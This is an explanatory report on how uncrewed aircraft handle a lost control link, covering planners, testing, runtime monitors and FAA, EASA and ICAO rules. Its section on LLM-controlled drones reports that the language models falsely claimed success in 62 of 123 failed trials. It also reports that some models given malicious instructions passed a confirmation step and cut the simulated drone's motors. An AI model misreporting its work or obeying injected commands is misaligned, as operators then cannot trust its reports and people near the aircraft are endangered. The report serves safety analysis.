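Opponents mainly object that software may attack the wrong thing when nobody can intervene. Antena 3 reports that drones that select their own targets can home in on an object more precisely than a human pilot, but that critics expect them to make more mistakes and to fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. Both can be true, because a drone can hit a propane tank precisely without detecting the people next to it. The people who died in Zaporizhzhia were sheltering near a wall that the drone hit by accident. A remote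 pilot might have hit the same wall, but would have had a chance to see them and turn away.

Another objection to aircraft that start selecting targets only when the link fails is that a timer triggers the change, and the timer can give false alarms. On the made-up link with independent misses, a three-second timeout would falsely trigger the change about three times an hour. An enemy could also trigger it near civilians. If the aircraft may attack only targets that a person has already selected, that person's choice still stands after a false alarm.

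Limits on time and area both make continuation safer, but the time limit is more reliable under attack because the aircraft can measure elapsed time with its own clock. The aircraft uses its estimated position to stay within the permitted area, so false satellite signals that shift that estimate by 10 km also shift the area it actually stays within by 10 km. A procedure that allows an armed aircraft to continue therefore needs the time limit most, and should let the aircraft rely on the area limit only while an independent sensor agrees with the satellite receiver.

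## Letting the aircraft choose its own response

Time and area limits restrict what an aircraft may do without its operator, and most of the procedures described so far also fix what it will do within those limits. Someone on the ground chose the hold or route in advance, and the aircraft flies it even if a storm has since moved over the holding point. An aircraft that compared its options when the link failed could avoid the storm if it could detect it.

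*Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes a scale of autonomy from 0, for a radio-controlled drone, to 9, for a fully autonomous vehicle. At level 1, an aircraft flies a mission planned in advance. At level 2, it switches between stored plans according to its situation, and at levels 3 to 5 it also handles faults and contingencies. The Shadow, which always flies to its one holding point, is at level 1. If it carried three holding points and picked the one with the least wind, it would be at level 2.

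At the lower levels of autonomy, the person who writes the lost-link route can inspect every leg before take-off, and a controller can look up the route. An aircraft that makes its own plan can use its actual fuel, the wind it measures and the traffic it detects, which that person could only estimate. But nobody else knows the plan until the aircraft announces it or starts to fly it. Like a stored route, an onboard plan can't account for news that reaches only the operator, such as a runway closure.

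### A planner for an aircraft without an engine

*Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, February 2026) describes a planner that makes such a choice. Tekaslan and Atkins designed it for an aircraft emergency and tested it on engine failures, so it doesn't deal with lost links. The aircraft can then only glide, and the planner has to find a runway and a path to it within seconds, while keeping away from other traffic and, if required, from populated areas.

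The planner's inputs are the aircraft's position, height, course and gliding performance, a steady wind that is assumed to be known, a list of runways, a map of population density and three maps of airspace risk. The first risk map divides the airspace around Washington, D.C., into 9,000 cells and shows how much traffic to and from Reagan National Airport passed through each cell during nearly nine hours of 29 January 2025. The other two cover helicopter routes and prohibited zones.

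**Choice of runway.** The planner scores each runway and picks the highest score:

$$U = 0.5U_\gamma + 0.1U_w + 0.05U_d + 0.15U_c + 0.15U_m$$

Each term has a maximum of 1. The first, U<sub>γ</sub>, has the largest weight and is higher for a steep direct line to the runway, because an aircraft with height to spare can take a detour. The next two are higher for a headwind and a large runway. The last two are higher for airports without commercial traffic and airports that aren't military.

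**Cost of a path.** At every point, the planner computes a risk from the local traffic density (T), the closeness of helicopter routes (H) and the closeness of prohibited zones (P), each between 0 and 1:

$$r = 0.5T + 0.25H + 0.25P$$

The planner adds up the risk over time. Forty seconds in the busiest traffic cell, well away from helicopter routes and prohibited zones, add 20 seconds to the total. It then adds an estimate for the rest of the route, based on the remaining distance, the glide angle, the alignment with the runway, the population below and the average risk in a cone in front of the aircraft.

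The planner searches for a path by trying different manoeuvres from the aircraft's current position, working out where each would lead, and extending promising paths until one reaches a point a nautical mile before the runway. This doesn't guarantee the best path, because the planner's estimate for the rest of a path can be too high. A stricter version found the best paths, often with no airspace risk, but took minutes. As a fallback, the planner also computes a Dubins path, made up of straight lines and turns of constant radius, in well under a second. In fully automatic use, the aircraft flies whichever path has the lower risk.

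Tekaslan and Atkins simulated 1,000 engine failures of a Cessna 182, a small propeller aircraft, considering only airspace risk. Both methods found a path in 975 cases. The search gave clearly lower risk in 621 of these and the Dubins method in 95, with little difference in the rest. The search cut average exposure from 8.1 to 3.9 seconds, where one second of exposure equals one second in the highest-risk airspace.

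In the search's best case, the engine failed 4.9 nautical miles west of Reagan National at 8,309 feet. The Dubins path lost height by turning through the departing traffic, for an exposure of 79.8 seconds. The search found a gap between arrivals and departures where the aircraft could circle to lose height, which reduced the exposure to 0.04 seconds. In the search's worst case, its path had an exposure of 39.6 seconds, compared with 11.8 for the Dubins path. The planner gives traffic less weight near the end of a descent into a busy airport so that the search finishes sooner, and in this case that kept the aircraft in the arrival corridor for longer.

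A second set of 1,000 cases added the risk to people on the ground. The search had the lower combined risk in 72% of the cases in which both methods found a path. In one case near Joint Base Andrews, it reduced the exposure to traffic from 5.6 to 0.32 seconds but raised the ground risk, which the planner also measures in seconds, from 27.6 to 148. The person who set the planner's weights had decided before the flight how much danger to people below was acceptable to protect other aircraft, which is a value judgment. The aircraft is therefore still following instructions given in advance, but their consequences are harder to see from a set of weights than from a list of waypoints.

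On a laptop, a search for a path to the first-choice runway took on average 2.9 seconds when the planner included only airspace risk, and 9 seconds when it included both risks. The target was three seconds, about the time needed to stabilise a Cessna 182 after its engine fails. When the planner also had to try other runways, the slowest run took more than six minutes.

### What would carry over to a lost link

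The risk maps and the method of adding up exposure would work equally well for an aircraft that has lost only its link. Such an aircraft can climb, hold and fly much further, so its route would be limited by fuel instead of height. The planner would also have more time. If it started as soon as the link dropped, the four-minute wait proposed to ICAO's panel for en route flight might be long enough for the stricter search that takes too long after an engine failure.

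The runway score would need more work for lost-link flights. The planner chose College Park, a small airport without commercial or military traffic, in 314 of 1,000 cases, more often than any other airport. The formula doesn't account for automatic landing equipment, which an uncrewed aircraft needs when it has no link, so the planner would first have to exclude every runway where the aircraft couldn't land by itself. The planner also chose Reagan National 278 times. Controllers would stop other traffic there for an aircraft without engine power, but they would have much less reason to do so for a lost-link aircraft with hours of fuel left.

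Some of the planner's safeguards depend on a link. In one proposed mode, the planner offers both paths to the pilots or ground operators, who choose between them. Tekaslan and Atkins also suggest updating the traffic map by satellite during the flight. Without updates, a map made while the airport's traffic flows north could send the aircraft against the traffic after the wind changes, as the filed approach did in the Oakland simulation.

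Even a planner that follows a fixed formula is hard to predict from outside. Suppose an aircraft can choose between two civil airports with the same headwind. The commercial one is 6 nautical miles away and has the largest runway. The other has no commercial traffic and a runway half as long and half as wide. If the aircraft is equally high above both, the formula ranks the small airport higher as long as it is less than 8 miles away. If the small airport loses its headwind, that limit falls to 6.3 miles. A controller who knew the formula would still need the aircraft's wind estimate to predict where it would go.

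Tekaslan and Atkins mention another use of the planner that avoids much of this problem. Before departure, it could compute paths for many points along the flight plan and store them. For lost links, an operator could inspect these paths and file them with air traffic control, and the aircraft would later pick one according to its fuel and the wind. This is level 2 on the scale. The aircraft could not respond to something entirely new, but among civil traffic that limit is usually worth accepting because controllers would have a short list of routes to protect. The aircraft should also keep to its first choice unless that path becomes unsafe, since controllers would have to start again after each change.

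### The drone that flew on for 243 seconds

The landing planner can weigh only the quantities in its formula. A language model accepts instructions in ordinary words, so it might be able to weigh circumstances that nobody has reduced to numbers. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) presents a server that lets different language models command drones through their autopilots. A later revision of the paper includes a test from 16 August in which the researchers killed the controlling program in mid-mission, and the aircraft flew on for 243 seconds with no controller attached.

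The drone was simulated, and the program controlling it was a fixed script with no language model. The script sent one command to start a survey of 25 waypoints, and the server loaded the whole route into the autopilot, which flew it. After the script was killed, the drone reached four more items on its list while no controller was attached to the server. The mission was 96% complete when a new controlling program connected, and the drone then finished its survey, returned and landed.

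The aircraft followed its stored route during the silence, so in lost-link terms its response was to continue. The server also had a few fixed rules to return when the battery fell to 25%, land at 10%, and return after crossing the permitted boundary. It left the handling of a lost link to the autopilot's own settings, which the test never triggered because the server stayed connected to the autopilot throughout. The server logged the waypoints as the autopilot reported reaching them.

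The test therefore shows that a drone with its whole route on board doesn't need the program that sent the route, which is useful for anyone whose ground software might crash. The test doesn't show how the drone would respond to a failed radio. The drone also made no choice, because nothing in this design revises the route during the flight.

Fixed rules can also fail without anyone noticing. The software library that reads the battery defines charge as a fraction between 0 and 1, but with one version of ArduPilot it returned 77 for a battery at 77%. A rule to return when the charge fell to 0.25 would never have taken effect. Ramos Silva and Burke found the mismatch and changed their server to convert the reading.

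When language models supervised a long survey themselves, only three of nine scored trials succeeded. The models also couldn't keep time. In 110 simulated flights, the models were told to hold for about ten seconds, but the holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 were within two seconds of the request. The models had no clock and no wait command, so they could pass time only by making further requests to the server. Lost-link procedures rely heavily on timeouts and timed holds, which should stay in the autopilot.

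The models also reported success in 62 of the 123 trials that failed. In 30 of those, they were repeating a false success message from the server. One model declared its mission complete while giving its position as 1,209 metres from the launch point. An operator with a working link might notice the contradiction, but if the link were lost, the model could go on to the next stage of a procedure although the previous stage had never finished.

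The eleven models in the main tests ran on their providers' computers, so a drone that lost its connection would also lose the model. The researchers also tried small models on a laptop. The two that completed the set of missions managed a basic flight and stayed inside the permitted area, but failed all six multi-step missions. A model that can run on board may therefore be too weak for the job, at least at the size they tested.

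The server's hard limits worked better. In 110 trials, the models were told to fly to a point 50 km away, far outside the boundary. They declined 48 times, and the server blocked the command the other 62 times. A confirmation step was less reliable, because some models that had received malicious instructions completed it and cut the simulated drone's motors. If a model ever chooses a lost-link response, the limits on that choice should be in software that the model can't change or bypass.

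### Commander's intent

Armed forces have long had to give orders to people who may later be out of reach. In US military doctrine, a commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at its end. Subordinates receive it along with their tasks. If they are cut off and the plan no longer fits, they can change or drop a task and still serve the purpose.

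Suppose an aircraft has to photograph bridges A, B and C over a flooded river and then return, so that an ambulance convoy leaving at 16:00 can choose a bridge it can cross. The link fails at 15:15, just after the aircraft photographs A, which has collapsed. From then on, pictures can reach the convoy only if the aircraft brings them home.

- The waypoint list takes 15 minutes to B, 15 more to C and 25 to get home. The aircraft arrives at 16:10 with a complete set of pictures, after the convoy has left.
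- The purpose makes a picture of one usable bridge before 16:00 worth more than all three afterwards. The aircraft can fly home from B in 20 minutes and arrive at 15:50.

A planner could express this much with numbers, for example by assigning 100 points for a picture of a usable bridge before 16:00 and none afterwards. NATO's constraint messages could carry the deadline, but not the reason for it.

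But suppose B is standing with shallow water across its deck. The aircraft has to judge whether an ambulance could cross. If it couldn't, the picture of C matters more, and the aircraft also has to judge whether the convoy would wait ten minutes for it. A human crew might know that the drivers had waited in the past, but an aircraft would need that knowledge in its instructions or its training. The aircraft might also conclude that the quickest way to deliver the pictures is to land beside the convoy on a crowded road. Landing there would serve the stated purpose, so the order must also contain the limits that a human crew would take for granted.

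Commanders give this freedom to people whose training they know and whom they can hold responsible. Ramos Silva and Burke's flights with real drones provide slight evidence that a language model can take unstated wishes into account. They replaced a sentence in its instructions saying that the aircraft was a simulator with a truthful statement that it was real, protected by a safety layer and watched by a safety pilot. The model then added a health check before take-off that it had previously left out and that nobody had asked for. Acting on a purpose requires this kind of inference. However, this is a single observation, and it also shows why such a system is hard to predict, since a small change to the instructions produced a step that nobody had planned.

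### Collaborative combat aircraft without a link

This problem could be severe for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets being developed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force ultimately wants 1,000 of them, according to *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026). The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Officials have said much more in public about who supplies the aircraft's software than about what the aircraft do if their link fails.

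The most direct claim comes from a supplier describing its own product. Shield AI (2026) says that its Hivemind software "understands commander intent" and keeps working where "the datalink goes dark". "Understands" could mean anything from following a stored list of priorities to exercising the kind of judgement needed in the bridge example. The claim is weak evidence until someone publishes a test in which the link fails and the plan no longer suits the situation.

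The programme's reported flights don't establish how the aircraft would respond to a lost link. ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026) reports that the YFQ-44A used mission software from two companies on a single flight, about four months after it first flew in late 2025. SpaceWar reports that a four-hour flight of the YFQ-42A demonstrated software control, but a human operator controlled the aircraft from the ground. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target. Air Force Materiel Command emphasised that humans retain oversight of weapon release, but its summary of the test doesn't cover the loss of the link.

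At a 2026 symposium, Air Force officials distinguished flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, from mission autonomy, which handles tactics (Cantwell, 2026, *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*). They want to be able to replace the mission software without changing the flight controls, ideally improving it from one day to the next. They also want every crew in a large formation to trust the aircraft to stay in its assigned airspace, keep its distance and behave predictably. Crews are to build that trust by repeatedly watching the aircraft do this. Cantwell's account of the discussion doesn't mention lost links.

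These two aims conflict if the mission software also decides what happens after a lost link. Crews could spend months learning how an aircraft behaves when it loses its link, only for an overnight update to change that behavior. Competition adds to the problem, because the Air Force opened the mission software market to six vendors in June 2026. It would be safer to put the first response, such as holding inside the assigned airspace for a set time, in the flight software, which changes less often. The mission software could then choose what to do next, within fixed limits. A fighter pilot would know what an uncrewed wingman would do first after losing its link, whichever company's mission software was on board.

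## Testing the procedure and meeting the rules

Putting the first response in software that rarely changes helps only if that software works. A fault in a lost-link procedure can stay hidden for years because the procedure runs only when the link is down, so testers have to cut the link on purpose. They usually review the stored plan and simulate the flight first, then cut the link on the ground and in the air.

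### From the desk to the air

A review should start from the plan downloaded from the aircraft. The reviewer picks points along the mission and works out where the aircraft would go if it lost its link there, at what height, with how much fuel, and how the flight would end. This can catch errors such as a home point in the wrong hemisphere, but only if the reviewer picks a point where the plan goes wrong.

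Simulation can cover far more points. Simulating a link loss at each minute of a one-hour mission, in three winds and with two fuel loads, takes 360 runs, which a computer can finish overnight. The results are only as accurate as the model. If the simulator's programmer worked from a written description of the procedure, the runs test only that description, which may differ from what the aircraft does. The two versions of the ArduCopter procedure, which differed on the third strike, could each pass a simulation of this kind. Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the real autopilot computer to simulated sensors, is better because it runs the code that will fly.

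In ground tests, done with the propellers removed, each way of cutting the link tests a different failure. Switching off the station's transmitter tests a complete loss of the uplink. Closing the control program while the radio stays on tests whether the aircraft detects that nobody is commanding it. Some aircraft won't, because the radio maintains the connection. Blocking only the downlink tests whether the station detects and reports the fault.

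In flight tests, a safety pilot needs a second link to take over if the procedure fails. That link must not supply heartbeats to the timer under test, or the procedure will never start. A sensible first test is to cut the operator's link for less than the timeout, which the aircraft should ignore. The second test is to cut it for longer than the timeout, which should start the procedure. The third is to restore the link halfway through the procedure, to test the handback to the operator.

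Even a long run of successes proves less than it seems to. If the procedure fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below some value, a team with no failures needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Thirty test cuts of the link without a failure show only that the procedure fails less than about one time in ten. Showing a failure rate below one in a hundred takes 299 cuts without a failure, and showing one below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. The cuts also have to resemble real losses. Three hundred cuts in level flight on calm days give little information about a loss during a climb in strong wind.

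### Combined failures

Accidents such as Nogales, where the engine had already stopped, are a reason to test a lost link together with a second failure. Six kinds of failure make 15 pairs, or 30 if the order matters, and testing each ordered pair in five phases of flight makes 150 cases. A team can simulate all of them but can fly only a few. The best cases to fly are pairs with a likely common cause, such as an electrical fault that disables both the radio and a sensor, and those for which the team doesn't trust its simulator.

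The table below is an invented test plan for the patrol aircraft from the STANAG 4586 example. After a 10-second timeout, the aircraft holds over farmland for 12 minutes and then flies home around the west of the town.

| Phase of flight | Link lost | Second failure | Expected behaviour | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | Both directions | None | Refuses to take off | Log shows the command and the refusal |
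| Climb | Uplink | None | Climbs to 150 metres before turning | Recorded track and height |
| Patrol | Both, for 5 seconds | None | Stays on patrol | No change of mode in the log |
| Patrol | Downlink | None | Starts the procedure after the station stops transmitting | Times in both logs agree |
| Patrol | Both directions | Generator | Flies home without holding | Over the airfield with at least 5 minutes of battery left |
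| Hold | Both, then restored | None | Keeps holding until the operator takes control | Log shows the operator's command before any change |
| Way home | Both directions | Satellite navigation | Opens its parachute while still over farmland | Landing point inside the chosen area in every simulated run |

The generator row shows how a test can fail even when the aircraft follows its stored route exactly. After the generator fails, the engine still runs, but the autopilot depends on a battery that lasts 25 minutes, or 1,500 seconds. Both failures happen at the east end of the patrol, 6 km from the hold. The route home from the hold is another 18 km, and the aircraft flies at 30 metres per second.

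- Waiting for the timeout: 10 seconds.
- Flying to the hold: 200 seconds.
- Holding: 720 seconds.
- Flying home: 600 seconds.

The total is 1,530 seconds, so the autopilot loses power 900 metres short of the airfield. The row fails because the procedure does not make the hold depend on the generator.

Suppose the designers add a rule that a generator failure cancels the hold. The aircraft now needs 810 seconds and arrives with 11.5 minutes of battery left, which passes in simulation. In the air, the team can send the autopilot a false generator warning while the real generator keeps running. This tests the decision at little risk, but it doesn't test the battery, so the team also has to discharge a battery on the ground with the same equipment switched on. If an old battery on a cold day lasts only 18 minutes, the margin shrinks to 4.5 minutes, below the five-minute limit, and the row fails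 again. The team should write down the limit and the battery's age and temperature before the test, so that it isn't tempted to decide afterwards that 4.5 minutes is close enough.

### Runtime assurance

A test table works for a procedure with a few branches, but much less well for a planner that computes a new route each time or for a language model, because nobody can list everything such software might do. With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to prove that the complex software is always right. A simple monitor tracks the aircraft in flight, and if it is about to cross a set limit, a switch transfers control to a simple recovery function, such as a climb, a stop or a parachute. Engineers can then concentrate their proof on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

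The standard practice for this design is ASTM F3269. The standards body ASTM International first issued it in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and widened it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. In outline, it requires the developer to define the limits, detect an approaching violation early enough for the recovery to work, and give the protective parts the level of assurance that the hazard requires. The complex function can have a lower level of assurance because the safety case doesn't depend on it staying within the limits. If there are several recovery functions, the developer must also decide which takes priority.

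"In time" is the hard part. For a drone with rotors that must stop before a boundary, the monitor has to act at a distance of at least

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

where v is the speed over the ground, t the delay before braking starts, a the deceleration and e the possible error in position. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and an error of 10 metres, d is 70 metres. An 8 metre-per-second tailwind raises the ground speed to 28 and the distance to 122 metres, even if the drone brakes equally well. A monitor set for calm air would act too late.

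To handle a lost link, all of this has to run on board. The operator can't tell the monitor whether a strange manoeuvre is deliberate, and alerting the crew doesn't count as a recovery. The recovery function must also suit the location, since "return home" is a poor choice if the route home crosses the boundary.

A simple monitor can still be wrong. Ramos Silva and Burke's low-battery rule was simple enough to verify on paper, but its input was in the wrong units. Similarly, if false satellite signals give the planner a wrong position, a monitor that uses the same receiver gets the same wrong position. A monitor also checks only the limits its designers set. A boundary monitor would not detect a planner's error if the planner chose a legal, well-separated approach to the wrong end of the runway.

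### What the FAA requires

In the United States, the requirements for a lost link depend on the size of the aircraft and the kind of approval. Part 107, the rule for drones under 55 pounds, normally requires the aircraft to stay within the pilot's sight. Before take-off, the pilot must check that the control links work and brief the people taking part on contingency procedures. The pilot must also make sure that the aircraft poses no undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. The rule lets the pilot decide whether the aircraft should hover, land or return.

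Flights beyond the pilot's sight have needed individual approval. AUVSI, the drone industry's association, describes the result in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* as a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that limited how far companies could expand. To get a Part 107 waiver, an applicant has to show that the flight can be safe under the waiver's conditions, so the lost-link procedure becomes part of the safety argument. Larger aircraft fly under the certificates described earlier, which require a documented lost-link procedure.

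The FAA comes closest to prescribing a behaviour when it certifies a design. Its criteria for the Matternet M2, a delivery drone certified in 2022, require the aircraft to respond to a lost link by automatically carrying out a predetermined flight, hold, landing or termination. The manufacturer chooses the action and must put it in the flight manual, together with the minimum link performance. The manufacturer must also show through testing that a probable failure of the link doesn't make the aircraft leave its permitted area or go out of control, and that the pilot can regain command after a loss. Each failure test must take place in the most critical phase of flight.

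### Part 108 in December 2026

The FAA wants to replace most of the individual approvals with a general rule, Part 108, for low-altitude flights beyond the pilot's sight. It published the proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, on 7 August 2025. The law gave it 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported in the first days of that month that the rule was still not final and had been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July. Until a final rule takes effect, operators need a waiver or an exemption.

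According to AVweb's *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period*, Part 108 would set performance-based requirements for drone flights and for outside services that support them, such as traffic management. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards accepted by the FAA. Much of the detail about lost links, including the tests, could therefore end up in those standards, and an operator who reads only the regulation may not learn what the aircraft has to do.

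The final text may not differ much from the proposal. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry event that what is already public is "very much what's coming". But the FAA reopened comments for two weeks from 28 January 2026 on right-of-way rules, which directly affect lost links. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to yield to drones. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and flights over the most densely populated areas.

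A drone without a link can't receive an order to move aside, so this change would sometimes put the duty on the only pilot who can still act. But that pilot would first have to see a small drone and then guess what it will do next. AVweb also mentions a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

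### The European method: staying inside a volume

European rules put medium-risk drone flights in a "specific" category, in which the operator normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, and accepted by EASA. The operator estimates the risk to people on the ground and the risk of meeting crewed aircraft. These two estimates place the flight at one of six levels, and higher levels require more safety measures and better evidence. The operator's own declaration may be enough for a low-risk flight, whereas a high-risk flight can require an independent party to check the claims.

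SORA divides the space around a flight into zones. The drone normally stays in the flight geography. Around this zone is a contingency volume, which the drone may enter while a contingency procedure, such as a return after a lost link, brings the situation back under control. These two zones make up the operational volume. Below and around the operational volume is a ground risk buffer, where the drone should come down if it leaves that volume. The simplest rule makes the buffer at least as wide as the drone's flying height, so a flight at 100 metres needs a buffer at least 100 metres wide.

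If the procedure handles a lost link inside the operational volume, the event is therefore abnormal but not yet a loss of control. The timeout determines how far the drone flies before it responds. A hand-flown drone that keeps its last stick position for 10 seconds at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres. If the contingency volume is 100 metres wide and the drone was heading for its edge, it leaves after as little as five seconds. A boundary monitor can act before the timeout ends. The one in the earlier example needs 70 metres to stop the drone in calm air, so it could act at the edge of the flight geography and still keep the drone inside the operational volume. In a tailwind above about 5 metres per second it could not, and the operator would need a wind limit or an earlier trigger.

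Containment is SORA's term for keeping the aircraft out of neighbouring areas. The requirements get stricter as those areas become more dangerous to enter. Version 2.0 had a basic and an enhanced level. At the enhanced level, the chance of leaving the operational volume had to be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure could take the aircraft beyond the ground risk buffer. Version 2.5, which JARUS published in 2024, has low, medium and high levels.

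Showing a rate of 1 exit in 10,000 hours by flying alone would take about 30,000 hours without an exit. Deliberately cutting the link can shorten this a great deal. If the link fails once in 100 hours, according to records, and nothing else adds to the risk, the procedure can fail once in 100 link losses and still meet the limit. Showing that it does takes the 299 successful cuts calculated earlier. Real operations have other causes of exits, so the procedure would get only part of the allowance and need more cuts, but a team can still do them in weeks.

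SORA sets a safety level and requires documented procedures, but it does not specify whether the aircraft should hold, return or land. The separate European product rules for several classes of mass-produced drone go a little further by requiring a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, if that fails, to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others.

### ICAO and the date that may move

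ICAO's standards cover international flights by remotely piloted aircraft. They take effect mainly through national rules, such as the draft from the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji. A country that can't comply with a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference. An operator planning to cross a border therefore has to read both countries' rules.

The two most relevant ICAO documents are Annex 10, Volume VI, which covers the control link, and Annex 6, Part IV, which covers the operation of the aircraft. Volume VI was adopted in March 2021 with an applicability date of 26 November 2026. Part IV applies to certificated aircraft whose operators are authorised to fly internationally, according to ICAO's *Annex 6, Part IV*. These operators will need a special certificate, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. ICAO's 2021 presentation *RPAS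 SARPs Development* lists requirements for operating with a lost link among the drafters' main subjects.

Part IV was also due to apply from 26 November 2026, but Diotalevi reports for the controllers' federation that ICAO's technical commission has recommended a delay until November 2030. The Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) expected the ICAO Council to consider a postponement at its session from 23 March to 2 April, and supported the postponement. The stated reason was to align Part IV with the remaining rules for these aircraft. If the delay to 2030 was approved, the link standard will apply four years before the operating standard. An operator should check with its national authority which date applies before making plans.

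The link standard mainly sets definitions and duties. The "decision time", which is the longest an interruption can last before it counts as a lost link, has to suit the airspace and conditions, but ICAO's definition gives no number. The operator must state the quality of service it needs, and an outside company that supplies the link agrees to it in a contract covering safety, performance, service area and security. The standard comes closer to requiring a documented plan than to setting a safety level. In the 2021 edition, several technical chapters, including those on particular satellite and ground radio systems, still contained only the words "to be developed".

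Diotalevi reports that ICAO's secretariat has accepted the controllers' request for initial link performance values for specific situations, especially over the high seas. Early work on these values suggests that remotely piloted aircraft might need more distance from other traffic, particularly around airports, to allow for delays in the link. He considers this a defeat for a panel that had assumed controllers would notice no difference.

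He also led a tabletop test of the draft rules. Experts worked through them in weekly meetings and found mostly minor items that needed clarifying. At the secretariat's request, they looked for gaps and checked whether the rules could be applied, but did not examine whether the rules were safe. The exercise is useful evidence that the documents fit together, but it doesn't show how an aircraft behaves when its link fails.

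### Should a rule name the behaviour?

The FAA, EASA and ICAO rules mostly leave the choice between holding, returning and landing to the operator or manufacturer. This is partly because aircraft differ, and partly because a rule naming one response would soon be out of date. According to FedScoop, Meachum said the department didn't want to be "tied in knots" in a few years by a rule that kept out new technology, and didn't want to protect companies already in the market. For example, a rule requiring drones to land at once after losing the link, written for drones that can't detect people below, would force a later drone flying over a street to land there even if it could safely reach an empty field.

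Performance-based rules also focus on results. If a rule only requires the aircraft to return home, an operator can comply with a route that crosses a crowded beach. A limit on the chance of the aircraft leaving a set volume of airspace, or of hurting someone, at least makes the operator examine that route.

The objection is that other pilots can't predict what a drone will do from the safety level it meets. Suppose three delivery companies fly drones over the same suburb, all meeting the required safety level. When the link fails, one company's drones hover for two minutes, another's climb and go home, and the third's land in the nearest clear space. A police helicopter pilot who sees a drone stop in mid-air can't tell whether it will stay there or climb into the helicopter's path. If that pilot also has to give way, as Part 108 might require of a helicopter that isn't broadcasting its position,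 the safest direction to turn depends on how the company programmed the drone, which the pilot doesn't know.

Performance targets are also harder to verify than prescribed behavior. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a drone hovers for 30 seconds and then lands, but checking a claim of one failure in 10,000 hours takes test records, statistics and trust in the assumptions behind them. Small operators may find prescriptive rules cheaper, because they can follow them without hiring anyone to build a safety case.

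The objection matters more when other aircraft share the airspace. Inside a volume that other traffic stays out of, an unusual response mostly affects the operator, so SORA's approach of enforcing the boundary makes sense. In airspace shared with airliners or helicopters, the rule should at least fix how long the aircraft stays on course before it turns. For low-altitude delivery, which falls somewhere between these cases, the industry standards behind Part 108 could limit the aircraft to one or two permitted manoeuvres in the first minute after a lost link, which a tester could check with a stopwatch.
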